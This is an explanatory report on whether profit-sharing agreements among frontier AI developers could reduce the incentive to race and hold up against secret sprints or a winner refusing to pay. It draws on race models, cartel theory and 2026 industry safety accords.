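# Can profit-sharing agreements among AI developers survive the incentive to defect?

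## What profit sharing among AI developers would mean

In a profit-sharing agreement, AI developers promise, before anyone knows which of them will earn the most, that the one that does will pay part of its profit to the other signatories. This is meant to make losing less costly, so that competitors have less reason to hurry and more room to spend on safety. Economists have long studied related arrangements, such as research joint ventures, in which rival firms fund or run research together, and cartels, in which rivals agree to limit competition to raise their joint profit. For AI, profit sharing is still only a proposal. It concerns the few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and others in China.

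### Why a race can cut into safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper starts from a race in which coming first earns more than coming second, and second more than third. A lead is valuable for ordinary commercial reasons, since patents or secrecy can protect it, customers find it troublesome to switch, and the leader gets an early pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. Safety effort is the money, computing power and time that a developer spends on making a system safe rather than more capable, and those resources could have gone into speed.

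Suppose one company moves some of its engineers from testing to training the next model. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse. The others can recover their places by doing the same. Once they all have, the order is roughly what it was at the start, but every system is more dangerous than it needed to be. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all held back, but each expects to do better if it doesn't.

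AI developers face two separate incentives, the contest effect and the hazard externality. The contest effect is the incentive to speed up because arriving earlier takes some chance of winning away from rivals. It would exist even if AI were harmless. The hazard externality is the part of the disaster risk created by one developer that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores. A serious accident could hurt rival companies, their customers and people who never used the product, but the company at fault would pay for only some of the harm because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Profit sharing acts directly on the contest effect, but its effect on the hazard externality is harder to say.

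Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected those pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. They also conceded that their argument depends on a real advantage to being first. In many industries, later entrants did better because they could copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the same is true of AI, developers have less reason to race.

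Investors are betting on very large rewards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### What the companies would share

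The prize is the extra profit that goes to the developer who ends up leading the market. The pooled fraction, *f*, is the share of the prize that all signatories, including the winner, divide equally. If the prize is *V* and there are *n* signatories, each loser receives *fV/n* and the winner ends up with (1 − *f*)*V* + *fV/n*. The winner therefore gets (1 − *f*)*V* more than each loser, a gap that shrinks from the whole prize to zero as *f* rises from 0 to 1.

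Askell and colleagues give a simple way to see why this matters. They treat the choice between care and haste as a game between two companies. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. A company's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both do. Care is then the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

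Sharing the prize raises *b*, because a careful company that loses still collects something, and lowers *c*, because a reckless winner has to pay out some of its winnings. It doesn't change *p*, at least at first, because a company that distrusts its rival has no new reason to think the rival is careful. It also doesn't change any non-monetary reward for being first, such as fame or a say in how the technology develops.

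The sharing could take several legal forms, and they differ in what a dishonest winner would have to do to get out of paying.

- **Cash payments out of profit.** The winner writes a cheque each year for the agreed fraction. This follows the definition most closely, but someone has to decide what counts as profit and how much of it is "extra". A winner could shrink the figure by spending heavily on new data centres or by booking income in a subsidiary.
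- **A revenue share.** Each signatory pays a percentage of sales. Sales are harder to disguise than profit. On the other hand, a company can have large sales and still lose money, and it would owe the payment anyway.
- **Shares held in one another.** If four developers each held an eighth of every other, the winner's gains would spread in roughly the way that pooling half the prize would spread them. Ownership changes hands at the start, so nobody has to be persuaded to hand it over later, though a winner might still issue new shares to dilute its rivals or move the valuable work elsewhere. One-way holdings of this kind already exist: Google has been an investor in Anthropic since 2023.
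- **A joint company.** The developers put their frontier work into one firm that they all own. There is then no race among the owners and no payment between them to dispute. There is also no competition left between them in that work, and an owner could still keep its best people and ideas at home.

### Paying rivals and paying the public

Several better-known proposals also call for sharing AI profits, but with the public. Under a windfall clause, an AI developer commits to giving away a set share of any profits so large that it could earn them only through a breakthrough that transforms the economy. Another proposal is a public fund that holds stakes in AI companies.

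If every developer promised to give half of a $100 billion prize to the public, winning would be worth $50 billion more than losing, the same difference as if they pooled half the prize among themselves. But giving the money away would leave the companies as a group $50 billion poorer than pooling it would, so they have less reason to sign. The losers would also receive nothing, so they would have no financial reason to pursue a winner who failed to pay. And if only one company signs a windfall clause, the others' incentives don't change.

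The current pledges would share gains with the public, and they are small relative to what a winning company would gain. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported that Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. At the valuation they cite of close to $1 trillion, that is about $50 billion. This is a lot of money for a charity, but it barely changes what Anthropic's other shareholders gain if the company wins, and none of it would go to OpenAI or Google. They also reported that the companies had not yet settled how such plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

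### Two ways to break the agreement

An agreement only to share profits would not forbid developers from rushing, so the signatories would probably also promise to maintain their safety efforts. A developer can defect, meaning break the agreement, before or after the race is decided. Beforehand, it can secretly cut safety effort to improve its chance of winning, while still expecting a share of the winner's profits if it loses. Afterward, the winner can refuse to pay.

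Suppose the prize is $100 billion, four developers have signed, and a secret sprint would raise one developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, assuming the winner pays.

| Pooled fraction | Winner ends with | Each loser gets | Expected gain from the sprint | Saved by refusing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
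| 0.9 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 1 | 67.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 75 |

As developers pool a larger fraction of their profits, each gains less from racing in secret before the outcome is known and more from refusing to pay afterward.

The two also interact. A developer might expect the others to honour the agreement but not intend to pay if it wins. With half the prize pooled, it stands to get $100 billion for winning and $12.5 billion for losing, so the same sprint is worth $8.75 billion to it rather than $5 billion. If it thinks nobody will pay, the sprint is worth $10 billion again, and the agreement does nothing to reduce its incentive to race. A promise to share therefore slows the race only to the extent that developers believe, while they are still racing, that the payment will be made.

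Secret racing and refusal to pay are also hard to prevent for different reasons. Racing is hidden, so the other signatories will respond too late if the detection lag (the time between a defection and when they can respond) is longer than the race. A refusal to pay is usually obvious, but by then the winner may be far richer and more powerful than the companies it owes.

### Where things stand

A news search in December 2026 turned up no agreement among frontier rivals to share profits with one another, though a private agreement could exist without press coverage. The companies have announced cooperation on safety and pledges to the public, such as Anthropic's. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that was about to overtake it, but that promise concerned work rather than money.

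The companies now openly describe the problem that profit sharing is supposed to solve. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

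On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general idea within nine hours, mostly in short social media posts. Berkowitz noted that the four had yet to agree on what "slow" means. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Under Amodei's plan, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies. Chinese developers would be outsiders to an American agreement, meaning they would compete with the signatories without having joined.

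Profit came up in these discussions as an obstacle. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported Altman's statement that the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way, and added that it was unclear how anyone would monitor the parties to a pact. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also listed profit motives among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The remedies in that report were desks and access badges for outside evaluators, common safety standards and limits on speed, none of them financial. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. He also said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety, while Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A few days later, an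 OpenAI executive disclosed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

The nearest thing to a formal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out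 safety standards.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Amodei described it as only "a start". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In December the six companies agreed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The board committee that will review compliance is also due to hold its first meeting by January 31. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

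The auditors are the part of the Accord most relevant to profit sharing. Because they can see inside a developer, they might notice a secret sprint, or at least a collapse in safety effort, which would shorten the time it takes to detect a defection. But the Accord doesn't change the size of the prize, and the winner still keeps all of it.

### Three views

Supporters of profit sharing argue that developers guaranteed a share of the profits would have much less to gain from racing, and so would slow down and take more care. Sceptics think the agreement would fail because developers would race in secret, refuse to pay or never sign. Other critics worry that an agreement could do harm even if it lasted. Companies sure of their share might put less work into safety as well as speed, or use the agreement to limit competition at customers' expense.

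Some of this disagreement is about incentives, specifically how much of the race is about profit and whether a company that has pooled its winnings still has enough at stake to pay for safety. Much of it is about practical questions on which other industries offer evidence. Can rivals detect cheating in time to punish it? Can companies agree on shares when each knows only its own strength, and will the strongest join? Could anyone make a winner pay under an agreement that antitrust law might not allow?

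## The case that sharing the prize slows the race

Supporters of profit sharing can draw on several mathematical models of AI races. Most were built with other policies in mind, but their equations can be used to work out what sharing would do.

### From enmity to the pooled fraction

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts *s* from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore adds 0.1 to its score, but if it wins, the chance of disaster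 is 30% instead of 20%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit is in this position in a winner-take-all market, even if it doesn't hate its rivals, because it earns nothing in either case.

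Now suppose the teams are such companies and agree to pool a fraction *f* of the prize. The winner ends up with 1 − *f* + *f/n* and each loser with *f/n*. A disaster still pays everyone nothing, so only the ratio between those two amounts affects how the companies behave. Dividing both by the winner's amount puts them back on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, and enmity becomes

*e* = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* + *f/n*).

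If two companies pool half the prize, the winner gets 0.75 and the loser 0.25, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.67. With three companies it falls only to 0.75, because each loser gets a smaller share. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. For a company that cares only about money, a payment would have the same effect.

The effect on safety is easiest to see when no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes its victory riskier by ε. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1, so lower enmity means more safety.

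The table shows the chance of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give for the enmity figures. It sets μ to 1, which means that skipping all safety precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill.

| Companies and sharing | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two, no sharing | 50% | 67% |
| Two, half pooled | 25% | 52% |
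| Three, no sharing | 67% | 75% |
| Three, half pooled | 56% | 67% |

Pooling the whole prize brings the risk to zero in both columns. The risk is higher when companies know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. The leader's safety level is the gap between the top two capabilities divided by *e*. Sharing also lowers the risk when each company knows only its own capability, though by less. At higher values of μ, skill counts for more, so the risk is lower even without sharing.

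### Why a shared danger does not stop the race

AI developers need a further reason to be careful, even though a disaster would also ruin the company that caused it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. It finds that as the number of competitors grows, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, from achieving AGI.

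Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago public policy school's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe caused by someone else would hit a company whether or not it was still in the market. A company that drops out gives up the prize but still faces most of the danger, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reduces the point to a subtraction. Two rivals can each deploy a system worth *V*, at a cost of *I* to whoever goes first. The system is safe with probability *q*, and if it isn't, each rival loses *D*. With a fraction *f* of the value pooled equally, the two payoffs are:

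- going first: (1 − *f*/2)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: (*f*/2)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a company calculates how much better it is to go first, leaving (1 − *f*)*qV* − *I*. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change that figure, but pooling the prize reduces it directly. This is probably the cleanest argument for changing the prize through profit sharing, since the racers already share the danger but not the prize.

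Tan also calculated what fraction of the value the two rivals must pool to keep them from deploying before it is worthwhile for them together. The fraction is 2(1 − *q*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*]. If each rival's expected loss from disaster, (1 − *q*)*D*, equals the cost of deployment, they must pool two thirds of the value. If the expected loss is ten times the cost, they must pool 95%. Tan calls the remedy a windfall clause, but in the equations the money goes to the rival, which makes it profit sharing.

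The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Danger arises when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, permanent racing isn't an equilibrium, because a company does better by slowing down. In between, either racing or restraint can be sustained, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when the companies can't see each other's progress.

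So fear of disaster can restrain companies without any payment, if the danger is great enough and a rival will respond to restraint. The supporters' case for sharing profits fits better when the danger is low or moderate. Fudenberg and Koh do not model sharing, but in their equations a company that pulls ahead raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. If the two pooled their profits, the leader would bear part of its rival's loss, so pulling ahead would be less tempting.

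### Whether companies would want to sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, which companies can sign before the race starts. In their model, the clause takes effect only if every company signs, so no company risks being the only one bound by it.

Whether a company gains from signing depends on how it feels about the donations. Bova and colleagues measure this with "donation enmity", which is 0 if a company values the donated money as much as its own and 1 if giving it away is as bad as a disaster. Their main example has two companies with moderate enmity towards each other (0.5), and skill counts for somewhat more than in the table above (μ = 2). Both companies gain from pledging the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. They give up some of the value of winning,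 but the race becomes much safer, which matters because a prize is worth nothing after a disaster.

Companies benefit from signing in more cases when the race is more dangerous, whether the danger comes from more companies, a smaller role for skill, or greater enmity between the companies. When the whole prize is pledged, the highest donation enmity that companies will tolerate is 1 minus the payoff they expect without the clause. That payoff is small in a very dangerous race, so they have little to lose by signing.

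Bova and colleagues also compared early clauses, which companies sign before they know who is ahead, with late ones. Late clauses were easier to agree on in many cases, because a leader that knows the size of its lead can pledge just enough to make complete safety its best choice. With donation enmity of 0.5 or less, some late clause suits every company whenever the race is at all dangerous. Bova and colleagues still recommended starting early, because negotiations and safety research take time and because early clauses are credible, meaning that companies that signed one would usually still prefer it to no clause after learning where they stood. This credibility applies to staying in the agreement during the race, while a disaster is still possible, and not to whether the winner would pay afterward.

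The comparison favors signing early more clearly when rivals share profits. Bova and colleagues did not examine this case, but their formulas cover it. A selfish company gets back 1/*n* of every dollar in the pool, which is equivalent to donation enmity of 1 − 1/*n*. Such companies always gain on average by pooling before anyone knows who is ahead, because the money stays within the group and the race becomes safer.

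Once the leader knows that it is ahead, it has something to lose by signing. It will agree to a late clause only if *s* ≤ 1/(*n* − 1), where *s* is its chance of avoiding disaster without an agreement. With two companies this always holds. With three, the leader will sign only if that chance is 50% or lower, and with four only if it is a third or lower, because a leader that thinks it will probably avoid disaster anyway would rather keep the prize.

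### How much slower the race might be

These models show whether sharing speeds or slows the race, but their units (enmity, scores, capabilities between 0 and μ) don't correspond to months or dollars. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns numbers to a race among AI companies and separates the contest effect from the hazard externality.

Gan looks at a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Gan holds the safety share at 5% and lets developers choose the capability share, which sets their speed. Going slower gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model appears, but it also leaves the world exposed to each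 model for longer.

Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period. (A total hazard of *H* means a catastrophe probability of 1 − *e*^−*H*, where *e* is here the mathematical constant. A value of 1% a month means that each extra month lowers *H* by 0.01.) In Gan's main scenario, a month is worth more when developers are going fast. A developer therefore slows down until the value of a month drops to the lowest level at which it would still accept the delay. Gan calls this level the developer's hurdle, and a developer with a higher hurdle races faster.

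A developer's hurdle depends first on what it gains by arriving a month sooner. Earlier profits are worth the discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Arriving sooner also improves the developer's chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against any rival by *e*^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead over two otherwise equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33% to 55%. The value of better odds also depends on π, the prize as a share of everything the developers will be worth at the end, which Gan sets at one half. With *N* developers, this gain, called the contest effect, is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. When *N* is 3, it is 2.5% a month, ten times the gain from earlier profits, and the two gains total 2.75% a month.

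The hazard externality then multiplies that figure. A catastrophe at one developer would wipe out all three, but the developer deciding how fast to go counts only its own loss, a third of the total. It will accept a month of delay only if the month lowers the hazard by three times its private gain, or 8.25%. In general the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

which here is 0.75% + 7.5%. If a single rule set the speed of all three, nobody would gain on anybody by hurrying and the rule would count every developer's losses. The hurdle would then be *r*, or 0.25%.

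The racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that suits them best, they put in 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance.

Gan does not model profit sharing, so what follows is an extension of the equations and not one of Gan's results. If the developers pool a fraction *f* of the prize, they compete only for the remaining 1 − *f*, while the total value of the industry stays the same. The hurdle becomes

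*Nr* + (1 − *f*)κ(*N* − 1)π.

Pooling half the prize lowers the hurdle from about 8.3% to 4.5% a month. Gan gets exactly the same hurdle when arriving early counts for half as much, and in that case the takeoff period lasts about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. The formula assumes that a loser starts to receive its share of the pool when its own system is ready. If the money came when the winner's system was ready, a loser couldn't get it sooner by hurrying, and the hurdle would be slightly lower, at about 4.4%.

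Other arrangements lead to hurdles for which Gan gives results, or which fall between them:

| Arrangement among three developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
| Half the prize to charity | 5.75 | 22–28 | 53–66% |
| Half the prize pooled | 4.5 | 29 | 49% |
| 73% of the prize pooled | 2.75 | 37 | 33% |
| Whole prize pooled | 0.75 | 55 | 12% |
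| All value pooled, not only the prize | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |

Pooling the first half of the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, and pooling the second half lowers it by another 37. A token agreement would therefore do little. Pooling 10% of the prize, for example, would leave the hurdle at 7.5%.

Giving part of the prize to charity slows the race less than pooling it because the developers as a group have less to lose in a catastrophe, and what remains of the prize makes up a larger share of what each still hopes to earn. This assumes that the developers place no value on the donation. If they valued it, the effect would be closer to that of pooling.

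Pooling the whole prize ends the contest but leaves the hazard externality, because each developer still owns the rest of its business alone and ignores the others' losses in a catastrophe. To remove that externality too, the developers would have to pool everything they will be worth, for instance by each owning an equal share of all the companies. Each would then bear a third of everyone's losses and receive a third of the benefit from its own early arrival, which is the same balance as under the common rule. Each would still ignore harm to everyone outside the group, so the 6% risk suits the developers rather than the public.

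Some comparisons in Gan's model support sharing the prize. Pooling half of it leaves a lower chance of catastrophe than either raising every developer's safety share or having one developer slow down alone, and about the same chance as a binding rule that delays everyone by up to a year (47%). Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance only to 54%, because developers respond to the greater safety by racing harder. If one developer alone slows to the common-rule speed, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the chance is 57%.

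The number of developers matters a great deal, though. Gan finds that four or five racing developers would put everything but the safety share into capability research, leading to an 81% chance of catastrophe. If five developers pooled half the prize, the formula gives a hurdle of about 6.9%, or roughly a 66% chance of catastrophe. There are five leading American companies, not counting any in China.

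### How far to trust the estimate

Gan's numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, gives the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research and chose κ to produce that result. Since getting paid sooner and the hazard externality explain only 0.75% of the 8.3% hurdle, the contest had to account for the rest. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race that fast under the other assumptions, but it can't show that the contest is this strong in reality.

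Sharing the prize would also reduce risk less if liability law already made each developer count all the harm from its own research. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between the racing and common-rule risks, lowering the chance of catastrophe by up to 63 points. With full liability already in place, that chance would be 33% before any sharing, and pooling the prize could lower it by at most 27 points. Averaging over the two orders, sharing first and liability first, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

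People who think AI is less dangerous should expect less from profit sharing. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7% a month, and nearly half of that has nothing to do with the contest. Pooling the whole prize would lower the risk from 25% to about 10%, compared with 4% under a common rule, and the average share of the gap due to the contest falls to 44%. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, the desire to get paid sooner and indifference to rivals' losses are enough to explain the racing speed, so the model gives no reason to think that sharing would slow it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not for a full-speed race, which would presumably be more dangerous, but they are low enough that the 75% scenario favors supporters of sharing.

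A more basic limitation of Gan's model is that research costs developers nothing, either in lost customer revenue or in spending on chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had already modeled a race in which developers buy the computing power they use for both performance and safety. When effort is expensive, a company that will be paid if a rival succeeds has less reason to make any effort, including on safety. An equal split also may not be the best one. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, found that collaborators can share efficiently by paying whoever makes the breakthrough a different amount from the others.

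Money may also not be the main motive. Tan considers a developer that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. For that developer, the disaster terms no longer cancel. If it puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80%, going first is worth an extra tenth of *D*, on top of any profit. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to go first. Executives at several leading companies have said they are in the race partly because they trust themselves more than their competitors, and pooling the prize would not remove that reason.

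These estimates also assume that every developer signs and that the winner is certain to pay. If developers expected any winner, themselves included, to pay only half the time, pooling half the prize would slow them only as much as pooling a quarter of it with certain payment. The hurdle would be 6.4% a month instead of 4.5%, and the chance of catastrophe would be between 53% and 66%.

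## The case that the agreement would unravel

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard.

Sceptics think profit sharing would only add another promise for companies to break. If no court will enforce the agreement, a company will keep it only if it expects to earn more that way than by breaking it. Economists analyze such situations as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every period and can respond to what the others did before.

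### When keeping the agreement pays

Suppose two developers have promised to maintain their safety effort. In each quarter that both keep the promise, each earns 10 (in hundreds of millions of dollars). If one races in secret, it earns 18 that quarter and its rival earns 2. The rival then finds out and races too, and from then on each earns 4 a quarter. Call the profit from cooperating *C* (10), from defecting *D* (18) and during punishment *P* (4). *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) builds its general model of competition among a few firms on the same three quantities.

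The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a company gives to next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + …, which adds up to *C*/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth *D* now and *P* in every later quarter, or *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, 8. The denominator is how far the defector's profit falls once the punishment starts, 14. The threshold is therefore 8/14, or about 0.57.

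Now suppose the two companies pool half their profit and split the pool equally, and a defector still pays in. The defector puts in 9, its rival puts in 1, and each takes out 5, so the defector ends up with 14 instead of 18. *C* and *P* don't change, because companies with equal profits each take out what they put in. The threshold falls to 4/10, or 0.40.

If the defector has *k* quarters before its rival responds, it earns *D* in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*). The table shows how patient the companies must be.

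| Profit pooled | Defector's profit per quarter | Threshold if the rival responds after 1 quarter | After 4 quarters | After 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Half | 14 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Half, but the defector stops paying | 18 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The last row shows the sceptics' main point about sharing. A defector that stops paying keeps the whole 18, and pooling no longer helps. But openly refusing to pay would reveal the defection, so a company that needed a year of secrecy would have to keep paying or falsify its accounts. If it reported a profit of 10 and hid the rest, it would end up with 16 a quarter, and the four-quarter threshold would be 0.84.

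These thresholds are less demanding than they look. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that δ equals 1/(1 + *R*) for a company that can borrow freely, where *R* is the interest rate per period. Even with a four-quarter lag and no sharing, a company would prefer to defect only if it discounted the future at more than 75% a year. With a three-year lag, that rate falls to about 20%, or 36% if the companies pool half their profit. Impatience alone would therefore not break an agreement between two companies unless cheating stayed hidden for years.

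Cooperation is harder to sustain among more companies. Ivaldi and colleagues consider *n* firms with identical products and costs. A defector takes the whole market for one period, after which everyone's extra profit disappears. The threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. It rises because each firm gets less from cooperating and has more rivals to take business from. If five firms pooled half their profit and a defector still paid its share into the pool, the threshold would drop to 0.67, the same as for three firms that share nothing.

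### Telling cheating from luck

Cartel members usually cheat by offering some customers secret discounts. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's success depends on whether its members can detect these discounts. Customers who are offered one may tell the cheater's rivals in the hope of getting a matching offer. If each discount has a 1% chance of reaching a rival, then 100 discounts carry a 63% chance that a rival will hear of at least one, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. Stigler concluded that cartels hold together better when they sell to many small buyers than to a few large ones.

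Before a developer racing in secret releases its model, it has no customers who could alert its rivals, but its employees and suppliers could. By Stigler's formula, if 300 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it to a rival, the chance of discovery would be 95%. But employees with shares in the company have more reason to keep quiet than a customer looking for a discount.

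Stigler also described an arrangement close to profit sharing. A cartel can assign each member a share of the market, inspect everyone's output and redistribute the gains and losses when members depart from their quotas, which makes secret price cuts unprofitable. He called this the ideal method of enforcement, unless inspection is costly or ineffective, "as with services". This supports the idea that sharing can remove the reason to cheat, but only if the members can measure what they are sharing. A developer's safety work and the capabilities of its unreleased models are much harder to measure than tonnes of cement.

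If the members cannot inspect one another, they have to judge from results whether anyone is cheating. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a gambler who suspects that a die is loaded. Someone who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but if they keep losing at that rate for 1,000 rounds, luck is no longer a believable explanation. AI developers release only a few major models a year, so their rivals would have few results to judge from.

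Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what a cartel can do if its members can never be certain whether one of them has cheated. The firms agree to limit output but see only the market price, which falls both when someone overproduces and when demand is weak. They therefore choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

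In this equilibrium (a set of strategies where no firm gains by changing only its own), nobody ever cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms fight them even though they know nobody cheated, because if they ignored low prices, a firm could cheat without being punished.

For AI, an unexpected leap by a rival would be the equivalent of a low price, since it could come from an honest discovery or a secret sprint. Suppose a leap happens in 10% of quarters without any cheating in the two-company example, and every leap sets off a permanent race. With a discount factor of 0.9, these false alarms reduce the average value of the agreement from 10 a quarter to about 7.2. The agreement then deters cheating only if a secret sprint raises the chance of a visible leap from 10% to at least 38%. If the companies pool half their profit and the defector pays, a rise to 24%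 is enough. Sharing would therefore let an agreement survive on weaker evidence, and the companies could also use shorter punishments, as Green and Porter's firms do.

### When the stakes are highest

Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) lets demand rise and fall, and lets every firm see current demand before choosing a price. A firm that undercuts the others gains in proportion to current demand, but its loss from punishment depends on the demand it expects in the future. In a big enough boom, the gain exceeds the loss. The firms prevent this by lowering the cartel price during booms, which reduces the gain from undercutting.

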